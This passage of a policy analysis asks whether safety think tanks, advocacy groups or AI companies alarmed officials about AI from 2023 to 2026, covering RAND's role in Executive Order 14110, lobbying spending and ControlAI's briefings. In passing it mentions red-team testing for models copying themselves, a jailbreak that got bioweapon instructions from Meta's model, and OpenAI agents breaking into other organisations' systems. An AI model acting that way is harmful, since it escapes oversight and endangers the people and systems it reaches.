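CNAS received much less, and at first only for particular projects. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* (2018) describes outreach led by Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary. Open Philanthropy also gave $24,350 for planning work on AI governance. Its *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a further $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on preventing military AI from causing a conflict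 by miscalculation. Scharre, whose research Open Philanthropy supported in 2020, later argued for licensing advanced AI.

The grants are poor evidence that money changed anyone's opinion. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny because of what he had already done, and his concern about advanced AI was part of his reputation. The money gave him staff and a research budget. Bordelon described a subtler effect to his Politico colleague Schreckinger in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions beyond naming an area of study. But because so many think tanks want its grants, he said, people who doubt that existential risk deserves so much attention are reluctant to say so on the record. If he is right, officials who consulted several think tanks would have heard more agreement than existed.

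### From the White House to RAND

Matheny ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, before he founded CSET. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior posts in Biden's White House, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became president of RAND. Jeff Alstott, a former IARPA programme manager, also worked for both White House bodies before joining RAND as a senior information scientist. Politico described both men as prominent in effective altruism.

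While in government, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, another expert from CSET, to help with AI policy. Drawing on government records, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan, whereas Horizon paid its own fellows. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken direction only from the president and senior aides. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

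These careers support the premise about access. People from institutions that Open Philanthropy funded were working on AI in the White House more than a year before ChatGPT, and in 2023 the officials who wanted help with an executive order could turn to former colleagues. They also make it harder to tell when any influence occurred, because if Matheny alarmed anyone in the White House, he may have done so as a government official in 2021.

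### RAND's proposals in the spring and summer

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by licensing them, and wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, confirmed the contents to Politico and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final.

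The email shows that Alstott, a member of the network, was promoting licensing on Capitol Hill two weeks before Biden's officials met the chief executives on 4 May, so he was not simply repeating what the companies told the White House at that meeting. It is weaker evidence that his efforts had any effect, because the figure of 40 is his own and nobody has reported what the staff thought of the proposal or whether they passed it to a legislator.

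On the day of the email, Matheny testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. Its senior Republican was Mike Rounds, later one of Schumer's three partners on AI legislation. Matheny told the senators that the use of large models to develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation "poses grave risks", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recommended that the government use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models.

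He repeated the idea to the House Science Committee on 22 June in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), this time suggesting that reporting should start at 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁶ operations or 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Operations are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale. He also wanted developers to assess risks before training a model and, before releasing it, to carry out safety evaluations and red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. His case was partly commercial, as he argued that safety standards had helped American aviation and pharmaceuticals by winning consumers' trust, and that a major accident could make the country lose its lead in AI.

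### The Senate hearing of 19 September

Alstott testified on 19 September before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, chaired by the Democrat Maggie Hassan with Mitt Romney as the senior Republican. He said that existing AI could help terrorists plan biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone actor would eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions. Romney then said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico quoted the remark as a sign that Alstott's message had "landed with its intended audience".

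The full transcript, in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), suggests instead that Romney was alarmed before any witness had spoken. In his opening statement, he put himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful and said that "the frightening side has the edge, at least in my own thinking". He already knew of proposals to track powerful chips, test new models before release and create a federal AI agency. His later remark that a witness had underscored his fright fits this opening, since "underscore" implies that he was already afraid.

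Romney also said that senators had been receiving many briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community", but he did not name them or say that they had frightened him. He thought the three witnesses were closer to "the nitty gritty", which suggests that he trusted think-tank specialists more than the luminaries on technical questions. This is some evidence that the network influenced him, because a warning from a trusted specialist could have strengthened an existing fear, but it does not show where the fear came from.

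Hassan was also already worried, saying in her opening statement that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists to develop unconventional weapons. She later repeated a warning from the Senate's closed AI forum the week before, where a researcher had told senators that his team needed only $800 and a few hours to get instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI system. That warning, which did not come from RAND, is one of the few specific warnings that the public record shows a senator repeating from one meeting to the next.

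The third senator to speak, Republican James Lankford, seemed less alarmed. He wanted a definition of "responsible AI" and asked who would own government data once companies had used it to train their systems.

The witnesses gave different messages, although Open Philanthropy supported two of their employers. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, said that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He also played down the danger Alstott had stressed most. For biological weapons, he said, "the information barrier is already extremely low", and other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority than worrying about chatbots. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies spoke about drones, engineered pathogens and forged video. He compared AI to electricity, which started many fires before companies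 and governments made it safe.

Alstott was more cautious under questioning than in his prepared remarks. When Hassan asked about the biological risk, he answered that researchers were still "in the process of identifying what the size of that risk is". RAND was still running an experiment comparing teams that designed an attack with AI to teams that did so without it. He had therefore said that existing AI could already assist attackers before RAND had its best evidence on how much difference the assistance made.

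Romney also complained that he understood "about half" of the witnesses' recommendations, and he thought it unrealistic to expect senators to draft safeguards themselves. A legislator like him may be very frightened of AI and still leave the wording of any rule to someone else.

### What RAND did for the White House

Biden signed the order six weeks after the hearing. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft it. The fullest summary of that report in an official document is a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) from Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent of the order who was then the committee's senior Republican. Cruz wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. He also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days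 before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson later described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a think tank can submit long drafts that officials then rewrite. Neither account shows how much of RAND's wording survived, and "substantial" may refer to the length of the drafts or to their effect.

Politico obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about RAND's work on AI, and Schreckinger reports that some feared it had become a vehicle for effective altruists' ideas. Bordelon told him that it was not unusual for former officials at a think tank to help the White House, and that the controversy came from these officials' links to a movement with ties to the leading AI companies.

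Hiday told Politico in October that the year's grants from Open Philanthropy did not affect RAND's recommendations, and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He also rejected the charge of distraction, saying that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. According to the standing statement on its testimonies, RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them and names the funders of its published research.

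RAND's most politically important work on AI in 2023 fell largely outside the quality checks and funding disclosures that it applies to its studies. RAND says that testimony "is not a research publication", Alstott's licensing proposal was not a RAND report, and drafts for the White House are not published research. Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic raised a further question about independence, which Hiday answered by calling him a "financially disinterested trustee".

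The other two think tanks gave similar assurances. CSET told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. CNAS said that it took no institutional positions and accepted money from a broad range of sources. Murdick's testimony supports CSET's claim of independence, since he publicly disagreed with a concern that its main funder was known to take seriously.

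### What section 4 required

The central provisions of section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) rest on the Defense Production Act. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to make companies report any current or planned work on a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a potentially dangerous general model. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and to hand over the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, those results had to cover, among other things, help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws and the possibility of a model copying itself.

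For the time being, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies and other organisations also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

A second group of provisions required the commerce secretary to propose rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report foreign customers who trained very large models and make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

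Biden asked for assessments of how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also told the Office of Science and Technology Policy to create a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Federal agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require the researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Other parts of section 4 covered testing standards, critical infrastructure, cyber defence and the labelling of AI-generated content.

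### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's September testimony. He took this as a sign of RAND's "outsized role" in the order, which he saw as a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies. The first column of the table summarises the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), so that Cruz's claim can be checked against the order.

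| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in section 4 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of customers doing very large computations | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models | Close on reporting; customer checks cover only foreigners |
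| Developers of models above about 10²⁶ operations keep them secure against theft | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what security they have | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Much weaker: no independent assessor and no power to stop a release |
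| Companies and government share safety problems in a "safe harbor" | Developers must report test results to the government | Little resemblance: the reports are compulsory and carry no protection |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check who their customers are | The framework encourages suppliers to screen customers | Same aim, mostly by encouragement |
| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The framework covers the screening of sequences, and federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Close, but with no set length and only indirect compulsion |

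Cruz's claim holds only on a loose reading, in which the order "captures" a recommendation by addressing the same subject. Even on that reading, it is doubtful that the order captures the safe harbour. On a stricter reading, the White House adopted the reporting of clusters and much of the advice on gene synthesis, but required only a description of security measures where Alstott had wanted the measures themselves to be required. His most ambitious recommendation was the independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. At the hearing he spoke of giving a model "a green light or a red light". Section 4.2 requires developers to inform the government about their models but not to get its permission to release them, so it omits the licensing that Alstott had promoted in April.

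The RAND proposals and the order share specific details as well as general subjects. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears in Matheny's June statement, in Alstott's testimony and in the order. In April, six months before Biden used the Defense Production Act, Matheny proposed it as the legal basis. Two groups could easily think of screening DNA independently, but they are less likely to choose the same number and the same decades-old law. These matches support Politico's account that RAND helped write section 4.

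By contrast, the order's threshold for computing clusters was well above what Alstott and Matheny had suggested. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs roughly one or two quadrillion operations a second at the precisions common in AI training, so a cluster capable of 10²⁰ would need about 50,000 to 100,000 of them. Alstott had suggested 10,000 chips and Matheny only 1,000. Somebody in government, or another adviser, preferred a rule that would apply to far fewer companies.

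Other parts of section 4 have precedents outside RAND. The provisions on foreign cloud customers build on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Biden's order also directs officials to draw on existing government guidance when they write the DNA screening framework. Murdick and Allen discussed such screening at the September hearing. In July 2023, CNAS's *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023) gave the White House detailed advice on the most capable models, including on safety research, risk assessment and evaluations around a model's release.

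The September testimony is also hard to use as a measure of influence, because the order was then only six weeks from signature and RAND may already have been working on it. Alstott could have been telling senators what he had put into a draft, or what White House officials had told him they favoured. Matheny's statements of April and June are better evidence because they came earlier.

Cruz also understated RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The total was $26 million, but he gave it as $16 million, which covers the April and October grants and leaves out $10 million for biosecurity. Politico's figure of "more than $15 million" covers the April and May grants, because the article was published before the October one. The October grant came too late to fund much work on the order. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Cruz called it "the charitable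 arm of these AI companies".

### Whether the alarm came before the drafts

The White House may already have been alarmed when it received RAND's drafts. Biden had warned the chief executives of "enormous danger" on 4 May, and that month his science office publicly asked for advice on AI. Officials who have decided to act quickly on a technical subject need people who can write definitions and thresholds, and Matheny and Alstott were obvious people to ask. If so, RAND gave the White House the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists giving to their allies in Congress, and made it easier for officials to act on worries they already had.

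RAND could also have made the first approach. Alstott was promoting his licensing plan in Congress by 19 April, and he and Matheny had probably raised the subject with their former colleagues in the White House. A warning from them that spring might have persuaded officials that an order should cover catastrophic risks at all. But neither Schreckinger nor Cruz's letter establishes who contacted whom, or when. The president and his aides later said what had alarmed them, but none of that evidence comes from the drafts.

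Even if the White House approached RAND first, its choice of adviser mattered. A team that specialised in discrimination or labour law would probably have written different provisions for the same anxious officials. RAND's drafters thought hard about stolen models and engineered pandemics, and this may have determined which dangers received binding rules in section 4. RAND could therefore have influenced policy without making any official more afraid.

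The two best-known pieces of evidence about RAND therefore concern different people in different branches of government. Romney, a Republican senator, described his fear in public but had no known part in writing the Democratic president's order. The officials who received RAND's drafts helped write the order, but there is no comparable record of how worried they were before the drafts arrived.

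## Advocacy groups: open letters, lobbying and briefings

Matheny and Alstott could take their proposals to former colleagues in the White House. Most campaign groups had no such colleagues, so they tried to reach officials through open letters, registered lobbyists, briefings and the press. Their published demands make it fairly easy to see how their message differed from the developers', but it is much harder to find an official whose mind they changed.

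### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, but some signatories had commercial interests in AI. Emad Mostaque ran the developer Stability AI, and Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023.

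Officials noticed the letter but did not adopt its demand. In April a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI law cited it in calling for an international summit, though they found some of its statements alarmist. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, senators discussed the proposed pause with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the researcher Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Altman disagreed with the letter's framing, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, objected that the rest of the world would not wait. The UK government published its white paper in the same week as the letter, so the paper's description of existential risk as improbable shows what the government thought before the campaign began.

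The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its one-sentence statement of 30 May, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) note in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, that the signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed.

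Rishi Sunak responded almost immediately that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence in September, and Sunak quoted it in his speech before the British summit in October. He attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts and did not mention the Center for AI Safety.

That attribution suggests that the statement was persuasive mainly because of who signed it. A prime minister could easily have ignored a sentence from a small American nonprofit, but it was harder to ignore when the people building the technology had signed it. But three competing chief executives might never have issued a joint warning if the center had not written one and asked them to sign. The statement combined an advocacy group's organising with the companies' authority, so it supports both explanations.

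Officials in London responded more warmly to the statement signed by company heads than to the letter without their signatures, but the signatures may not be the reason. The pause proposed in the letter would have been costly and hard to enforce, whereas agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority committed nobody to any specific action. Between the publication of the two documents, Hinton had also left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Sunak had met the three chief executives.

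### Registered lobbyists

The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy both registered their first federal lobbyists in late 2023. Each disclosed spending nearly $100,000 on lobbying from October to December, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics told Bordelon that such rules would raise barriers for smaller AI firms and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination.

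These proposals set the groups apart from AI companies more than the extinction statement did. Altman had supported licensing, but no leading developer was campaigning for the whole package. The premise that the groups had a distinct message therefore holds better for their policy demands than for their descriptions of the danger.

The lobbying came too late to explain the alarm of 2023. By the last quarter of that year, Biden had already warned the chief executives and Sunak had announced his summit. In January 2024, the Center for AI Policy held a briefing for the House of Representatives, where it recommended that policymakers consider thresholds of computing power "like the EO", meaning the executive order Biden had already issued. According to the group's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future*, it also wanted Congress to reinforce the order with legislation.

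The table compares the two groups' spending with companies' spending. The 2023 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* and from PowerMap (2026), a website about political influence. The 2026 figures come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, and from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which the Project On Government Oversight published in October.

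| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | October–December 2023 | Close to $100,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | October–December 2023 | Close to $100,000 |
| Anthropic | All of 2023 | $210,000 |
| OpenAI | All of 2023 | $260,000 |
| Meta | January–March 2026 | $7.1 million |
| Amazon | January–March 2026 | $4.4 million |
| Google | January–March 2026 | $2.9 million |
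| Anthropic | January–March 2026 | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | January–March 2026 | $1 million |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million |

In one quarter of late 2023, the safety groups together spent nearly as much on lobbying as Anthropic, one of the newer developers, did in the whole year. They spent far less than the established technology companies. Meta alone reported about $19 million for 2023, although that covered all the subjects it lobbied on. The newer developers have since increased their spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to POGO.

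Lobbying counts show the same growth. The watchdog OpenSecrets found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 per cent on 2022, according to a 2024 Associated Press story on ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,332 people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2022, 2,210 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists that year. Some lobbyists work for several clients. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

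Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). But much of this lobbying is unrelated to severe risk. The clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 included Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association.

### Why money is a poor measure of persuasion

Even if every dollar concerned advanced AI, the totals would not show who alarmed officials, because the companies spent much of their money trying to make officials less worried. ABC News reported that most AI lobbyists in 2024 wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need to copy the EU's regulations. If they succeeded, higher company spending would have made officials less alarmed.

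Companies also differ in the policies they want. POGO reported that some favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered AI safety standards as well as export controls and cybersecurity. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), but they have not all backed the same policies.

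Spending on lobbying can also follow officials' concern instead of causing it. A company that expects new rules has a reason to hire lobbyists, so one would expect lobbying to rise after 2023 if officials were already alarmed.

Lobbying reports also leave out most of the ways either side could have influenced officials in 2023. A chief executive's visit to the White House costs the company almost nothing, and think tank research and invited testimony to Congress don't count as lobbying. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND in 2023 were at least 75 times as large as the two safety groups' combined spending on lobbyists that year. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, tracks former Biden officials who have moved into the AI industry. Their contacts are valuable to their new employers whether or not they register as lobbyists.

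Lobbyists on both sides described much of their work as teaching. Craig Albright, chief lobbyist for a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the Associated Press that his side was "pushing on an open door" because legislators wanted to learn. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, said that answering technical questions without asking for a vote was "incredibly powerful". Both men had an interest in saying so, but they agree that a lobbyist might influence an undecided legislator by teaching.

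Tegmark thought the contest was unequal. He compared academics' efforts to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. ABC News identified him only as an MIT professor, although he also led the group behind the pause letter.

### Resistance in Washington and the 2024 counter-campaign

*When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, published by Politico at the end of 2023, described a culture clash between effective altruists and the city's established policy specialists. Its sources spoke of both the newcomers' influence and its limits. Critics compared the movement to a cult, and adherents replied that the backlash had more to do with culture than with substance. These complaints are good evidence that people in Washington had noticed the network, and they suggest that its manner put off some of the people it hoped to persuade, but they don't show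 that any particular official became more or less worried about AI.

By the spring of 2024, a wealthier campaign was pushing the other way. Politico reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that IBM and Meta led a loose alliance with Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The alliance presented AI more as a business opportunity than as an existential danger, and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

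Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He told Politico that his colleagues were "much more realistic now" about AI and that its harms did not include "an army of evil robots". He also called licensing "the wrong path". Senator Todd Young, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, said that as people learned more about the models, they became more comfortable that the government's existing steps were broadly appropriate.

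The best-known convert was Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, but his change was smaller than it first appears. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, wrote in *The New York Times* in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out", two months before the pause letter, so neither open letter can have started his worry. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that as late as December 2024 he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. In 2024 he still allowed that fear might be justified, but he had raised his standard of proof for a law and first wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

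Politico credited the campaign with making key legislators tone down their rhetoric. This is plausible for Obernolte, who had long contact with IBM, although he may have been sceptical from the start. Lieu did not mention the campaign in his quoted remarks. Legislators could also have been calmed by a year without a catastrophe, or by Biden's order, which had already imposed reporting duties on developers. The same difficulties weaken the case that the safety network made officials alarmed.

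The campaign also shows why it is too simple to say that "the companies" alarmed officials. In 2024, Meta and IBM, which both build large AI models, were trying to calm the same legislators whom the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned a year earlier.

### An experiment on state legislators

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by randomly choosing which officials receive a message. Schiff and Schiff (2023) did this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

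The email had six versions. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some gave only the think tank's background, as a comparison. Each version also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Every email invited its recipient to a webinar for legislators that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

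Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent over the plain background email, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The researchers concluded that stories were as effective as expertise, and that ethical and economic emphases worked equally well. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that the appeal of ethical arguments did not depend on party.

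Well-staffed legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. Both descriptions fit Congress to some degree in early 2023, since it has far more staff than most state legislatures and had passed few laws on AI. An outside group with a vivid story might have found it easy to get members' attention. Senator Hassan's retelling of the $800 biological weapons demonstration from the closed AI forum fits that pattern.

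The experiment is good evidence that a think tank can attract legislators' attention by email, but much weaker evidence that it can persuade them an issue is urgent. Someone who opens a fact sheet may finish it unconvinced, and the researchers did not measure beliefs. They ran the study a year before ChatGPT's release, and the messages concerned competition and ethics, so the study cannot show how legislators respond to a warning about extinction.

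### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has warned hundreds of legislators about the danger. Its staff write to members of parliament they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to support a public statement. In *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, one of its advisers describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons and a similar share from the House of Lords. The rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

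By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. lgonza reports that about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a briefing. The group's own *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, which its leader Andrea posted in March 2026, says that many had never heard of the risks before. If that is accurate, ControlAI's briefings are the clearest case of an advocacy group telling legislators about severe risks from AI and soon winning their public support.

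However, the figures come from ControlAI and its allies. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and shares some members with it, a conflict of interest that lgonza discloses in the post. Nobody independent asked the legislators what they believed before and after the meetings. Legislators who accept an invitation to discuss extinction may already be more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. For example, ControlAI's website lists Viscount Camrose as a supporter, but he was Britain's AI minister at the time of the 2023 summit and would already have known the subject.

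The conversion rate also cannot explain all the signatures. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced politician, about 78 would have signed as a result, leaving nearly 50 signatures unexplained. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, and says some politicians signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

lgonza considers the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, having compared it with eight others. The comparison is less flattering if one counts only members of the Commons. ControlAI had fewer than 50 of them after 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won 87 in about a year. The earlier campaign had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, so ControlAI's result remains impressive for about three full-time staff working on an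 unfamiliar subject.

ControlAI's statement also relies on the developers' authority. In the opening, the group tells legislators that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and "CEOs of leading AI companies" have called extinction risk a global priority, a reference to the 2023 statement. ControlAI wants to stop the companies from building superintelligence, yet it cites their leaders' warning as evidence that the danger is real. The demand is clearly the group's own, but its success cannot show how well the network would persuade officials if the chief executives had kept quiet.

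Support in Parliament has not yet changed the government's policy. Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

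Ministers hear far more from industry. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's campaign aimed mainly at backbenchers, which partly explains the gap.

ControlAI is newer to North America. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that ControlAI's first staff member in Canada had briefed more than 135 legislators by November 2026, and that over 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the Canadian statement. In the United States, one to two staff met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in about nine months. ControlAI's American page gives the total as more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", which could be misread to mean that the group had met a fifth of Congress.

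These American briefings did not produce general alarm. On 4 September 2026, Irwin wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were focused on other issues, even though OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. A week later, Solender (2026) described alarm in Congress in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

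The sequence suggests that a warning from inside a developer can achieve in days what an advocacy group had not achieved in a year. The evidence is only suggestive, because security incidents had been accumulating, the Senate had been in recess, and legislators whom ControlAI had briefed may have been readier to believe the insiders. Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that speakers close to the network were in demand once Congress was already worried.

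Congressional aides, too, seem to value experience at an AI developer. After a conference in Washington in November 2026, ethanelasky (2026) wrote in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that aides working on AI safety bills wanted to hear from safety specialists, "especially current and former lab employees", and that too few of these conversations were happening. This is one participant's impression from private conversations, but it fits how Sunak quoted the extinction statement.

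### Grants to journalism

Officials also learn about AI from the news, some of which philanthropists help fund. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by newsrooms and independent journalists. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which Irwin described Congress's inattention.

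A grant of this kind could raise officials' concern without the funder ever contacting them. More reporters covering AI would mean more stories about its dangers, and a legislator who read them would have no reason to think of the donor. The effect would be very hard to trace, because the same reporters would also cover real incidents that deserved attention. The new fund cannot explain officials' alarm in 2023, because it came three years later.

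Philanthropists other than safety funders also support such reporting. The Associated Press receives money from the Omidyar Network for its coverage of AI, and disclosed this beneath its 2024 story about industry lobbyists. The AP says it is solely responsible for its content.

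## Company briefings and other sources of alarm

The strong version of the rival explanation is that the safety-advocacy network did more than AI companies to alarm officials. To test that claim, we need to consider what else the same officials were exposed to in 2023. Those in Washington were also hearing from the heads of the leading AI companies, famous scientists and worried voters, and many had tried ChatGPT themselves.

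### Altman's meetings in Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI had more access to American officials in early 2023 than any advocacy group is known to have had. By early June he had talked about AI with at least 100 legislators, Vice President Kamala Harris and some cabinet members, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). By comparison, Jeff Alstott of RAND said he had shared his licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

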